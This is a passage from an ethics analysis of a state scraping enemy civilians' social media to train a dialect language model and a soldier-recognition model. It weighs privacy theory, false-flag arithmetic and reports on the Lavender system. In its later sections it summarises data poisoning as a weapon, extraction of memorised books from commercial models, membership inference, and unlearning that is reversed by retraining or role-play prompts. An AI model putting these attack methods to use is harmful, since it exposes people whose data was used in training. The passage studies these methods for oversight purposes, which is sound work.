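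Skerker was writing about intercepted signals and images, which are more intrusive to collect than open posts, so a reviewer could reasonably allow A somewhat more. But the third and fifth kinds raise a problem even when the posts are public. When A scrapes every account in B, the woman who posted her brother's wedding is a random civilian, and A may check her photos for threats. If Model 2 then recognises the brother and an officer reads the rest of her posts to find out where he is stationed, she has become the relative of a target, and A is now collecting on her deliberately. Skerker holds that agencies should leave such people alone because nobody can help what career a brother chooses. He adds that a wife can't be expected to divorce her husband to avoid foreign surveillance.

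It would be unrealistic to expect A never to look at another photo on the same page. A workable rule would let officers use the picture in which the system found the soldier, but require separate approval before anyone studies the account of the relative who posted it.

### People as a resource

In every case where Skerker permits collection on a random civilian, the agency is looking for threats. Diagnostic collection checks whether somebody is a threat, accidental collection is a mistake made during that search, and collateral collection is a by-product of it. A's training of Model 1 on civilians' posts fits none of these categories. Its engineers want ordinary conversation for its own sake, much as Unit 8200's developers valued calls with no intelligence content. They do not suspect the people whose posts they use, have not mistaken them for soldiers, and did not collect their posts while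 pursuing someone else.

Using the data for general training therefore falls outside the permission. But that doesn't prove it wrong, because people need to give up a right only if that use would otherwise infringe it.

The best reply on A's behalf is that a dialect model infringes nobody's privacy, and Skerker's definition supports it. The engineers may well copy a significant amount about one person, which could meet the first part of the definition, but they do not need to attach any of it to her, and no human has to read it. Skerker compares people in a communication pattern to neighbours in a small town on the Canadian border. A new policeman watches them cross the street and notes who visits whom by hair colour and height, without knowing their names. The neighbours have no right to demand that nobody treat them as data points. A person whose slang helps a model predict the next word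 is in a similar position, and she published the slang herself.

The reply holds only if A's engineers strip out names and account details, since anyone who later opened files containing them might infringe the civilians' rights. Staff who check samples of the data for quality should also work from anonymous extracts, because they are people reading the posts. If the model memorises a post with a name attached, the post would again be linked to that person.

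Some critics would still object that treating people purely as material seems wrong in itself. Most people would condemn A's army if it forced captured civilians to translate for it, and a critic might say that Model 1 makes millions of B's people into unpaid translators against their own side. The comparison fails in the most important ways, because a forced translator loses her freedom, knows whom she is helping and may face revenge as a collaborator, while the woman in B has lost nothing that she could notice. Scraping is much closer to reading novels. A's linguists could learn the dialect from B's novels and radio plays, and few people would say that this wronged the novelists, though a novelist at least meant to address the world.

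A better argument against treating civilians as a resource concerns where collection stops. An agency looking for threats has reason to lose interest in people once it has cleared them, but an agency seeking training data does not, and more ordinary conversations may suit it better. The principle of discrimination normally protects harmless people by giving agencies less reason to collect on them. It does not protect them when the data is for general training, so the limit has to come from necessity, which depends on how much text the engineers need.

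Defenders also argue for Model 2, saying that collecting data on civilians helps A's forces spare them. Lahmann describes how supporters of military AI turn this into something close to a duty. They reason that the law of war requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify their targets, that better models improve verification, and that better models need large amounts of recent data from the place where the army will use them. A system trained on data from Afghanistan, for example, would make many errors in Mali. An army that accepts this reasoning can justify collecting data on everyone, all the time, as a way to protect them.

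The argument has force, because a misidentified civilian would gladly have given up some privacy to be identified correctly. But it holds only if the army uses the data to spare people. Lahmann cites reports on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza, which rated people as likely Hamas members by signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing address often. Civilians in a war zone also change address often, usually because their homes have been bombed. The reports say the army valued such systems mainly for producing targets faster, though some scholars dispute parts of these reports. A reviewer can test the same claim about Model 2 by asking how many planned attacks A has called off because the system showed that the target was a civilian. If there are none, A is not collecting on civilians to protect them.

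Lahmann's main objection is that privacy is the wrong way to look at this kind of collection. Systems that search for anomalies learn what normal behaviour looks like and treat departures from it as suspicious. Drawing on the political thinkers Rosa Luxemburg and Hannah Arendt, Lahmann argues that a people can govern itself only if its members can act together spontaneously, and that spontaneous action by nature departs from the normal pattern. Lahmann concludes that constant surveillance harms a people's right to self-determination, even if it never infringes anyone's privacy.

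This is a gap in Skerker's account, which deals with individuals one at a time. Lahmann's argument is strongest for Palestinians, who live under the control of an army that watches them and can detain them. It is weaker for people in B, whom A does not govern, and it hardly applies to a model that only learns a dialect. Lahmann's own examples of spontaneous politics also include the 2011 uprisings in Egypt and Tunisia, which broke out under governments that watched their citizens closely. Part of the argument relies on the claim that machine learning cannot understand context, which progress in language models has since weakened. But a system that understood context better could also be better at finding the organisers of a protest. If A occupied part of B, Lahmann's objection would apply almost fully to Model 2 there.

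### Doing to others what one would accept

Miller's principle of reciprocity, which judges a state's conduct partly by what others do in return, has a backward-looking version and a forward-looking one.

Retrospective reciprocity resembles the rule of an eye for an eye. If B has spied on A without justification, A may spy on B in return, but only for the sake of its national security and without doing more harm than B did. Prospective reciprocity is a tit-for-tat strategy meant to get states to spy on one another much less in the future. Miller would start with groups of liberal democracies, such as the five English-speaking countries that share intelligence and the members of the European Union. They could agree to respect the privacy of each other's citizens, and each would know that the others would respond in kind if it broke the agreement.

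Miller thinks only the retrospective version is realistic against authoritarian states for now, but it fits badly with bulk collection on civilians. If B's intelligence service scraped A's population, B's pensioners had no part in the decision, so scraping their accounts in return retaliates against the wrong people. Miller recognises this in demanding strict protection of private citizens. The prospective version is hard to apply in practice because tit-for-tat requires each side to notice what the other has done, and a state that would usually notice an invasion may never learn that a foreign army has copied its citizens' photos.

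Skerker's version doesn't require B to have done anything. Before using a method, the heads of A's agencies must ask whether their own people could tolerate the same treatment from B. Someone who hires a lawyer to sue a neighbour cannot complain when the neighbour hires one too. Skerker also wants officers to ask whether they would accept foreign agencies collecting on their own relatives.

For Model 1, the answer is probably yes. Most adults in A might dislike B's army learning their slang from their posts, but they could accept it in exchange for an army that understands the enemy. Model 2 is harder, because people in A would have to accept B's software searching their children's birthday photos for soldiers and B's forces acting on the results. A government that passes laws to keep its people's data away from foreign armies has already shown that it objects to at least some of this collection.

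Skerker warns technically advanced states that reciprocity depends on a method's purpose, regardless of how well the method works. If state A may use discriminating software to check state B's whole population for threats, B may check A's population with whatever tools it has, which may be crude. In the 1980s the East German secret police steamed open citizens' letters to look for subversive content. An American aid worker told Skerker that Uzbekistan's security service taped every visiting foreigner's calls on equipment that could record only thirty minutes, so it cut off each call after that. If B's face matching is much worse than A's, the people of A have to imagine living with B's errors, and they may decide that checking B's population is not worth it.

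The test rules out less than it appears to, and almost nothing between countries at war. Skerker finds it difficult to think of any interception so intrusive that a state facing a dangerous enemy could not tolerate it in return. The test rules out more in peacetime, when people gain little from their own agency's collection and so have less reason to accept a foreign agency's. People in states without major security concerns could not accept even the long-term storage of their messages.

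Another weakness is that Skerker sometimes uses reciprocity as a moral question about what people could accept, and sometimes as a prediction about what an enemy will do. The two lead to different conclusions when the enemy is too weak to respond. If a state's officers hold back only when they expect retaliation, the poorest populations get the least protection, although they have the same rights as everyone else. The moral question is the better one to ask, because the state's own people can imagine being collected on whether or not the enemy is able to do it.

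People in failed states, like those under a tyranny, have no legitimate agency acting for them, so collateral collection wrongs them too. Skerker still holds that they cede their claims against diagnostic and accidental collection, since foreigners' safety still matters just as much. He makes an exception for collateral collection that will help remove terrorists or drug dealers who prey on the local people. Agencies could easily use this exception as an excuse, so any agency that relies on it should be able to show that local people became safer.

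### Civilians who report enemy positions

Some civilians help their side's military. Someone in B might film A's tanks from a balcony and send the video to a channel that B's artillery officers watch. McDonald (2025), in *Digital Connectivity and Digital Informants in War*, explains why such informants matter more than they used to. In earlier wars, an informant described what he had seen, and an officer had to judge whether he had identified it correctly. A phone sends a picture and an exact location almost instantly, and gunners can use them at once.

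Whether such a person loses protection from attack is disputed. McDonald describes two readings of the rule that civilians are safe from attack unless they take a direct part in fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross and much of the humanitarian community read it as narrowly as possible. At its extreme, this reading allows soldiers to attack the informant only if B uses the information directly in an attack, and only during the second or so it takes to send the message. McDonald objects that no soldier could know how B will use a message or time a shot to the moment it is sent, so in practice the narrow reading protects people who are directly helping to kill.

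The wider reading covers too many people. If sending a tank's location makes someone a target, so might working out its location from public photos, which researchers and hobbyists do every day. The analysis is the same whether they publish the result or give it to an army. McDonald doubts that any principle can reasonably include digital informants without also including a huge range of people who merely have internet access, and expects the problem to grow as armies build these distinctions into AI systems.

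Collection is less serious than attack, so A can decide whether to collect without resolving that dispute. A person who sends B's gunners the position of A's troops poses a threat, and A may search for her messages and keep them. A also has an excellent reason to search public posts for pictures of its own vehicles, which is diagnostic collection in Skerker's sense. This does not mean that A may attack her, or that it may collect on her neighbours because they own phones.

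Governments can also make their own civilians look like informants. Ukraine's general platform for digital government services includes tools for reporting Russian forces. McDonald points out that people will find it hard to stay neutral if they cannot use a state's other online services without also having a reporting function. An enemy that treated having the app as evidence of informing would count nearly everyone as an informant. If A's developers want Model 2 to recognise informants as well as soldiers, it should look for a particular report, and never for the kind of person who might make one.

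### What A may collect from B's civilians

Model 1 is permissible even though it uses text from people who pose no threat. A cannot defend it as a search for threats, but a model trained on anonymous public text infringes nobody's privacy, provided A's engineers keep the text separate from the names. A's people could also accept B doing the same to them.

For Model 2, A may run software over the public photos of B's adults to look for soldiers, on the same terms as any diagnostic search. Officers should see only the matches, discard the wrong ones promptly, and leave soldiers' relatives alone unless they get separate approval. Training the system to recognize civilians is harder to defend, because A's staff must go through private people's albums by hand. A could ask its own citizens to volunteer photos instead, but if they dress differently from people in B, the system may make more mistakes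 about the civilians it is supposed to spare.

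## Weighing the military gain against the harm

Each time Model 2 mistakes a civilian for a soldier, the error counts as a harm of A's programme, to be weighed against the model's benefit to A's army. Before weighing them, a reviewer has to check that A needed the data at all. A necessary method can still do more harm than its benefit justifies, though officials often think it is enough to prove that nothing else would work.

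### Needed, and worth it

Miller distinguishes necessity from proportionality using the example of a police officer chasing a pickpocket. If the officer can stop the thief only by killing him or shooting him in the leg, the leg shot is necessary because it is the least harmful method that works, but it is out of proportion to a stolen wallet. Conversely, hidden cameras in a known terrorist's home may be proportionate to the danger but unnecessary if phone metadata would be enough. As with the pickpocket, even if A proved that it had no other way to find B's off-duty soldiers, it might still be wrong to search 20 million people's photos for them.

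In Miller's analysis, a benefit counts only if the method achieves it or probably will, so a model that doesn't work has no benefit to weigh against its harm. Miller also counts mostly harm to bystanders in war, because armies do not have to hurt as few enemy soldiers as possible. Harm to the civilians Model 2 misidentifies therefore counts against it far more than harm to the soldiers it correctly identifies.

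On the macro-level question of whether to have a database at all, Miller turns to a 2016 review by David Anderson, then Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. Anderson examined the British agencies' bulk powers, which included interception, hacking and the use of personal datasets such as electoral rolls and airline passenger records. He found that these powers played an important part in averting threats, and that alternatives, where any existed, were often less effective, slower, more dangerous, more expensive or more intrusive. Miller calls this a weak notion of necessity because it counts bulk data as necessary even when the alternative is merely more expensive.

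Anderson's reasons vary in strength. If the alternative to copying public posts is tapping phones, necessity favours copying the posts. Slowness matters when an attack is close, but hardly at all in peacetime. Cost is the weakest reason, at least for a state that can afford to build both models.

Anderson did not address proportionality. Miller thinks addressing it would require distinguishing databases that an agency creates for security purposes from those that already exist for other purposes. Britain, for example, would keep passport records whether or not its spies used them. But no one had combined data on 20 million adults in B into one file until A did, so A is responsible for any harm that results from the file's existence, including harm from a leak.

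Agencies can also defend a database by counting the operations that succeeded because of it. Miller notes that this total may justify a search that looks pointless by itself, because ruling out a link between a man and a terrorist can still help analysts map the network. But agencies have an incentive to remember their successes. The total is a fair measure only if it also includes the false leads and what happened to the people concerned.

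### Using something else, or using less

A's engineers have several substitutes for scraped posts, each with a weakness. They could license text from newspapers, publishers and broadcasters. B's own publishers are unlikely to sell to an enemy, but emigrants' newspapers might. Published text tends to be in the standard language, though, which was Unit 8200's problem with Arabic. The engineers could also pay volunteers among the emigrants and refugees from B who live in A. These people can consent, and some will be glad to help, but there may be few of them, and someone who left thirty years ago won't know current slang. A third option is synthetic text from another model. A model can't write convincingly in a dialect it has never learned, so synthetic text is more useful for enlarging a small volunteered sample than for replacing it.

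For Model 2, the substitutes cover only part of the job. Artificial images could teach the system to recognise a uniform or a badge without anyone opening a private album, but identifying who serves in B's army requires pictures of real people. A could still start with regiments' own pages and accounts whose owners openly present themselves as soldiers, and then find out how many more soldiers a search of everybody else would add.

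A reviewer can test whether more data still helps by having the engineers train Model 1 on a tenth of the posts, then on half, then on all of them, and compare the errors. If the model trained on half does about as well as the one trained on all of them, A did not need the other half. The test costs little compared with building the model, so a reviewer should be suspicious of a ministry that declines to run it.

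More data can even make a model worse. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, warns that AI agents are flooding social media with synthetic content just as military planners have come to depend on social media to understand civilian populations. Some of the false material is deliberate. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and a research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, have both published evidence of hostile content in the training data of widely used models. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's systems have the problem. If A scraped every account in B, it would collect B's propaganda along with ordinary posts. If A used a volunteered collection instead, it would know who had recorded each sentence.

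### Why sparing civilians seems to require watching them

The best argument for wide collection, made by supporters of military AI, is that an army has to know who people are in order to spare them. McDonald (2020), in *Information, Privacy, and Just War Theory*, follows this reasoning through with an example from the philosopher Holly Smith, in which a commander's lieutenants recommend bombing a compound that might house enemy soldiers. The commander has to find out whether it does, and whether civilians are inside. He must rely on intelligence staff, who often learn such things by watching people without their consent, including people who have nothing to do with the war.

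Armies used to rely largely on uniforms to tell soldiers from civilians. An army whose opponents dress as civilians needs other information to do this. Killing a civilian by mistake is much worse than reading her messages, so it seems right to read them whenever doing so makes the mistake less likely. But the same comparison applies to every other civilian, so the reasoning never gives the army grounds to stop. McDonald concludes that its logic leads to a total loss of privacy in war. He calls this attitude to information the "maximal" preference. In peacetime, people usually hold a "minimal" preference and want the state to collect only what it needs for its purpose.

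McDonald does not deny that killing is worse than violating privacy, and he accepts that a sensible theory of war will probably permit a wide range of privacy violations. He objects that just war theorists ask how much a soldier must know but seldom ask how anyone found it out, which makes gathering information seem harmless. If that harm counts too, an army faces a trade-off, because collecting less data may mean more mistaken attacks and more danger to its own troops, while collecting more data harms the people it watches.

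He also thinks it is a mistake to weigh one woman's privacy against one person's life. Privacy is partly a social good, which a whole society enjoys or loses together, so the comparison has to be between what surveillance does to B's society and what A's army gains. In war, one state also makes that judgment alone for another state's people, who cannot challenge it.

McDonald bases his main limit on Nissenbaum's theory that norms for sharing information depend on context. He argues that war can justify breaking the ordinary norms about who may know what, but only while the war lasts, and that this justification doesn't cover data people gave for another purpose, such as aid. An army may also say it needs information to protect people and then use it to target them. In Syria, the government, together with Russia, asked the United Nations for the coordinates of health facilities, ostensibly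 to avoid hitting them, and the UN supplied them. Attackers later hit a significant number of facilities, and UN investigators found it highly probable that the government or its allies had carried out some of the strikes.

These limits cover when collection must end and which sources are out of bounds, but not how much of B's society A may watch during the fighting. Smith's example suggests a tighter limit than McDonald draws from it. The commander already has a target and a duty to check it, so he needs to know about the compound and the people near it, but nothing about the rest of the country. Model 2 instead searches the whole population for people to propose as targets. This can endanger civilians as well as protect them, while checking an existing target can only protect them. McDonald remarks that this kind of collection is unnecessary where armies are easy to tell apart from civilians.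 If B's soldiers fight in uniform and from marked vehicles, A can spare most civilians without identifying them.

### Counting Model 2's mistakes

How many civilians Model 2 puts in danger depends largely on how rare soldiers are. Suppose B has 100,000 soldiers among its 20 million adults, instead of the 400,000 imagined earlier. Model 2 flags 90 per cent of the soldiers and 1 per cent of everyone else. A's engineers could truthfully report that it clears 99 out of every 100 civilians.

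It would flag 90,000 soldiers. But B has 19.9 million other adults, and 1 per cent of them is 199,000 people. Of the 289,000 people on the list, only 31 per cent would be soldiers. The same arithmetic gives very different results when the numbers change:

| Soldiers among 20 million adults | Civilians wrongly flagged | Soldiers on the list | Civilians on the list | Share of flags that are right |
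|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 1 per cent | 360,000 | 196,000 | 65 per cent |
| 100,000 | 1 per cent | 90,000 | 199,000 | 31 per cent |
| 100,000 | 0.1 per cent | 90,000 | 19,900 | 82 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1 per cent | 9,000 | 199,900 | 4 per cent |

The last row might describe a search for one kind of soldier, such as drone pilots. The system is as accurate as before, but almost everyone it flags is a civilian.

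Even if Model 2 caught all 100,000 soldiers while still flagging 1 per cent of civilians, the share of correct flags would rise only from 31 to 33 per cent. Collecting data on fewer people, which necessity also favours, would help much more. Suppose A searched only a million accounts with some visible military connection, 80,000 of them belonging to soldiers. With the same error rates, Model 2 would flag 72,000 soldiers and 9,200 civilians, so 89 per cent of its flags would be correct. A would miss 18,000 soldiers whom the wider search would have found, but would keep about 190,000 civilians off the list.

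Checking each flag also helps if the check is independent. An analyst who only looked again at the photo the system used would probably repeat many of the system's mistakes. A second test with the same error rates, based on entirely different evidence, would leave 81,000 soldiers and 1,990 civilians, so 98 per cent of the remaining names would be correct. At half an hour per name, checking all 289,000 people would take about 72 analysts a full year.

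The harm also depends on what a flag leads to. If an officer responds by looking at a few more public posts, the 199,000 mistakes do modest harm, spread across many people. If A's forces detained everyone on the list, the mistakes would be a catastrophe, and if they attacked everyone on it, the result would be a massacre. Model 2 could therefore be proportionate for one purpose and grossly disproportionate for another.

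A fair defence of imperfect systems is that A's officers would also make mistakes without them. If they would otherwise choose targets from informants' tips, and half the tips are wrong, a system that is right 82 per cent of the time would be an improvement. But the number of errors matters as well as the rate. Officers who act on 200 tips, half of them wrong, endanger 100 civilians, while the more accurate system, with its list of 109,900 names, endangers 19,900.

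The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that proportionality is a judgement about a particular situation, which no formula can settle. Her example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may approve a strike without going to a higher authority. Officers come to treat that number of deaths as acceptable. Commanders may also stick too closely to a machine's first estimate when new facts arrive, or come to trust the machine and stop checking it.

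Dorsey's warning also applies to the table. If a reviewer announced that 80 per cent was good enough, officers would soon treat that figure as permission, even for an attack on a house full of children. But without the arithmetic, a ministry could describe Model 2 as 99 per cent accurate and few people would notice the 199,000. Reviewers should therefore use the numbers only to reject a use, not to approve one.

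### What is known about Lavender

The closest real comparison to Model 2 is Lavender, the Israeli army's rating system in Gaza. Its ratings drew on surveillance of Gaza's population, so its error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of face matching on scraped photos. The reports on Lavender are useful mainly for their descriptions of how officers used its list.

The main account is an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose reporter spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Common Dreams. The Guardian reported at the same time that the army had identified 37,000 people as Hamas targets with the help of AI (UPI, 2024). According to the officers' account in Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, the intelligence unit checked a random sample of predictions by the AI system Lavender and concluded that 90 per cent were right. The army then approved its extensive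 use.

If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly flagged. The 90 per cent seems to be the share of flags that were right, as in the last column of the table, and by that standard it is high. To match it in a country with 100,000 soldiers, Model 2 could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 2,000. But the army's own unit did the checking, and the result depends on whom that unit counted as a member.

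The more serious allegation concerns what happened after the system flagged someone. Longreads (2024), quoting the investigation, reports that in the first weeks of the war officers did not have to examine why the system had chosen a person, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If all of B's soldiers were men and half of the civilians Model 2 wrongly flags were women, a check that removed the women would raise the share of correct flags from 31 to 47 per cent, and more than half of the people left on the list would still be civilians.

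A mistake could also kill more than one person. In the investigation that the AI Incident Database reproduces, sources allege that the army on several occasions authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill one senior commander.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute nearly all of this. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. It said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that it assesses the expected harm to civilians for each strike. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

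Part of the disagreement is about what the system does. Human Rights Watch (2024), which assessed four of the army's digital tools, describes Lavender as rating people by their suspected ties to armed groups. A later NZ Herald report likewise describes a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to be a militant. Such a score is hard to reconcile with the army's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist. The rest may be a difference between rules and practice, since the army cites its directives and the officers describe what they saw people do. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully check the reports without access to the systems.

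In the same statement, the army said that commanders judge proportionality by what they know before a strike, not by its results. That standard is fair to a commander, who can't be blamed for facts nobody had, but it is the wrong way to judge a system. After a thousand strikes, the results are the best evidence of whether the system's flags are reliable, and the people who decide whether to keep using it have no excuse for ignoring them.

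### Harms that nobody can put in a table

Miller lists further harms from bulk collection, including weaker individual autonomy and a loss of public trust, and describes them as gradual, shared and hard to quantify. Official assessments tend to omit these harms and compare a number of foiled attacks with a vague worry. Omitting them amounts to valuing them at zero, which is surely wrong.

Self-censorship is the most direct harm. If people in B learn that an enemy army is copying their posts, some will stop posting. A mother may no longer share news with relatives abroad, and a man who has filmed the wreckage of a clinic may keep the film to himself. Losing such films is particularly awkward for A, because private investigators now use them to identify war crimes and those responsible, and some of the crimes may be A's. It is not a harm if B's soldiers take down pictures of their barracks,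 since their commanders should have told them to do so anyway. A would also find it hard to measure how much of the silence it had caused, because posting falls in wartime for other reasons, such as power cuts and B's own censors. It would have to compare what civilians posted shortly before and shortly after news of the copying came out.

Loss of trust affects people outside the war. An aid agency needs families to give it their names and locations, and after what happened to the Syrian health facilities, families have good reason to hesitate. Miller points out that intelligence officers can also harm themselves, since they are citizens of the society whose trust they erode. That applies most clearly to surveillance at home. But A's officers also use social networks, and will have less reason to trust those networks if every army mines them for data.

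The newest of these harms is damage to the data itself. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that as armies rely more on AI to analyze large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilians who use it. Some Western writers already recommend this strategy. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* presents covert interference with an adversary's AI as an option for the United States and predicts that rivals will try the same against American systems.

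If B's army knows that A trains on public posts, it has a motive to fill B's social networks with false ones. These could mislead B's civilians, who use the same networks to find out which roads are open, and end up in the text that companies use to train ordinary translation and search tools. False pictures could also lead Model 2 to flag more civilians. B's army would be chiefly to blame for planting them, but A can foresee the response and would be giving B a reason for it. A single programme may add little to a problem that many armies are creating together, but each army that trains on civilian data increases its enemies' incentive to spoil that data.

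### What would tip the balance

A reviewer cannot settle the matter by reflecting harder on privacy and security. Most of what is missing is information that A could collect about its own programme:

- an outside count of the civilians whom Model 2 wrongly flags, with security guards, hunters in camouflage and others who look like soldiers among the people tested
- the performance of both models when engineers train them on less data, or on data that people volunteered
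- how long officers spend on each flag, what other evidence they consult and how often they reject it
- what later happened to the people flagged, including how many of those whom A detained or attacked turned out to be civilians

The case for Model 2 would be strong if A showed that one flag in fifty was wrong, that officers regularly rejected flags, and that the system had led them to cancel attacks. A critic would then have to explain why B's civilians were better off without the system. A rising number of people killed after being misidentified would settle the question against Model 2.

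Armies often fail to gather this evidence. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about Israel's systems. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons systems and its assessment of the risk of harm to civilians. The companies that own many of the AI systems may not give the Pentagon the data it needs to monitor them. Since only A can produce the records in this case, missing records should count against A.

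Model 1 passes both tests fairly easily if A is defending itself and its engineers can show that the last posts they added still improved the model. Its main harms cannot be counted, but A can reduce them by collecting less data. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, Model 2 fails for any use harsher than a closer look at public posts. At 0.1 per cent, it might direct analysts to people worth investigating, but nearly one in five people flagged would still be a civilian, so no officer should detain or attack anyone without separate evidence.

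## Keeping, deleting and reusing the data and the model

Once A has searched its data, nearly all the remaining records are about people it has no interest in. The usual safeguard is to delete those records, and Skerker excuses mistaken collection on innocent people only if this is done. Deletion also limits what later officials can do with data they did not help collect.

Agencies have a reason to delay deletion. Skerker thinks an agency in a dangerous environment might keep years of data so that it can search them if a new investigation shows that an old message mattered. But an agency could always give this reason, because nobody can prove that a record won't become useful later.

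The Netherlands shows how hard the rule is to enforce. CTIVD's *Beslissing klacht Bits of Freedom* (2022), a binding ruling by the Dutch oversight body, ordered the civil and military intelligence services to destroy bulk datasets. DutchNews.nl's *Security services ordered to destroy bulk data gleaned in hacks* (2022) reports that the five datasets all came from official hacks, covered people who were not under investigation, and had been kept well past the legal limit of 18 months. In a letter to parliament, the government maintained that bulk datasets can have lasting value, but accepted that by definition they include people who will never be investigated. According to EDRi's *Good news* (2022), the services blocked access to the datasets on the day of the ruling, and ministers promised to destroy them within three months.

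Four years later the oversight body examined the services again. Bits of Freedom, the campaign group that had brought the complaint, summarises the findings in *Dutch secret services AIVD and MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in order* (2026). Too many people had access to too much data, and the services were still keeping it too long and using it for purposes the rules don't allow. This happened under an overseer that can issue binding orders, so a reviewer should not take a deletion date on paper as evidence of deletion.

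### Why deleting the posts does not undo the training

Model 1 keeps what it learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The finished model runs without the posts, so A could delete them all without changing the weights. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in the law journal article *The Deletion Remedy* that deleting only the data may therefore fail to deter misconduct or prevent harm from the model's later use.

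Data is normally purged when it turns out to be about the wrong person. Training also removes this trigger, because engineers who want ordinary speech have no wrong person to discover. The obvious replacement is the end of training. Engineers will want to keep the posts for the next version of the model, which is another reason that never expires, but they do need to keep them briefly to check what the model has memorised.

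### What a model memorises

A model has memorised a text if someone can recover that text from its weights. In the usual test, researchers give the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training text and see whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models may memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences. If A trained Model 1 on a billion posts, the model could have memorised between 1 million and 100 million of them. The range is so wide that A would have to test its own model.

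Commercial safeguards do not reliably stop models from reproducing memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe trying to recover copyrighted books from four commercial models in 2025. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books yielded 10 per cent or less.

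Memorisation of famous novels is a poor guide to memorisation of private posts, because the web contains many copies of the novels. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that memorisation increases with the size of the model and with repetition in the training data. Model 1 is therefore unlikely to memorise a wedding caption that appeared once, but much more likely to memorise a message that thousands of people shared, such as one that accuses a named man of collaborating and gives his address. Such accusations are also the posts most likely to get somebody hurt. The same review reports that, among similar languages, those with less training text tend to show more memorisation, so results for B's standard language might understate the risk for its eastern dialect. A can reduce the risk by removing duplicates and personal details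 before training.

Tests for memorisation can easily mislead in either direction. A failed attempt to recover a post doesn't show that the weights lack it, since another method might succeed. A successful attempt doesn't prove memorisation either, because, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out, a chatbot asked to repeat a passage will reproduce text it never saw in training. A sound test compares posts that the engineers used with similar posts that they held back. A must therefore set some posts aside before training and delete the rest only after the test, or it will lose its best means of finding out what the model kept.

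### Finding out whether someone's posts were used

A person in B might want to know whether A trained on her posts. Researchers call a test for this a membership inference attack. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough such test on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn how differently the two kinds predict that text. They then checked which kind the model under test resembled.

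They scored the test by how often it ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the test never reached 0.7, and on their largest model it scored 0.553. When they trained a smaller model with two passes over half as much data, the test's score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. All these models were small by current standards, with at most about a billion weights. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal from a single record weakens as models and datasets grow, so newer tests combine many records to detect whether developers used a whole dataset.

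A woman in B therefore has almost no chance of proving that A used her posts, and a negative test would not prove that A didn't. An inspector might have more success testing whether A used a whole collection, such as a stolen household register. A defender of Model 1 could argue, mostly rightly, that if nobody can detect her contribution, it can hardly have hurt her. But Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how detectable a text was and whether they could extract it, so a low score does not rule out that the model can reproduce her post.

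### Making a model forget

If a test reveals a problem, A can remove the offending posts and retrain the model from scratch. This is the only sure remedy, but *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the computing cost of a single training run for a large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model's weights to remove the influence of particular data.

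The results so far do not justify calling unlearning deletion. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88 per cent of the supposedly removed knowledge came back after brief further training. It concludes that the methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass the standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. Unlearning can also remove too much. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* finds that the usual benchmarks can miss severe damage to harmless knowledge closely related to the target. If A tried to make Model 1 forget one village's posts, it might unknowingly damage the model's grasp of how the whole district speaks.

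Unlearning may still help block casual questions from A's own staff, but it protects much less against a thief, who could recover what A had hidden by training the stolen model a little further.

A better safeguard is to keep facts about people out of the weights. The system described in the Chinese patent application from the arms maker NORINCO keeps recent intelligence in a separate store that the model can consult, where a record can be erased like any other file. Model 2 has the same advantage if it compares faces with reference images. Once A deletes a man's photo and the numerical description of his face that the software made from it, the system can no longer match him. In that case, a purge works better on Model 2, the more dangerous of A's two systems, although it doesn't remove whatever the weights learned from the labelled photos.

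### Deleting the model itself

Regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy models as well as data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did so in 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had harvested from Facebook users and any algorithms that originated from that data "in whole or in part". In 2021 the FTC finalised a similar order against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had built face recognition models from its users' pictures. European regulators may do the same. Kagan (2024), in *What Happens If an AI Model Is Developed With Unlawfully Processed Personal Data*, reads a European Data Protection Board opinion as allowing remedies from a fine to deletion of the model.

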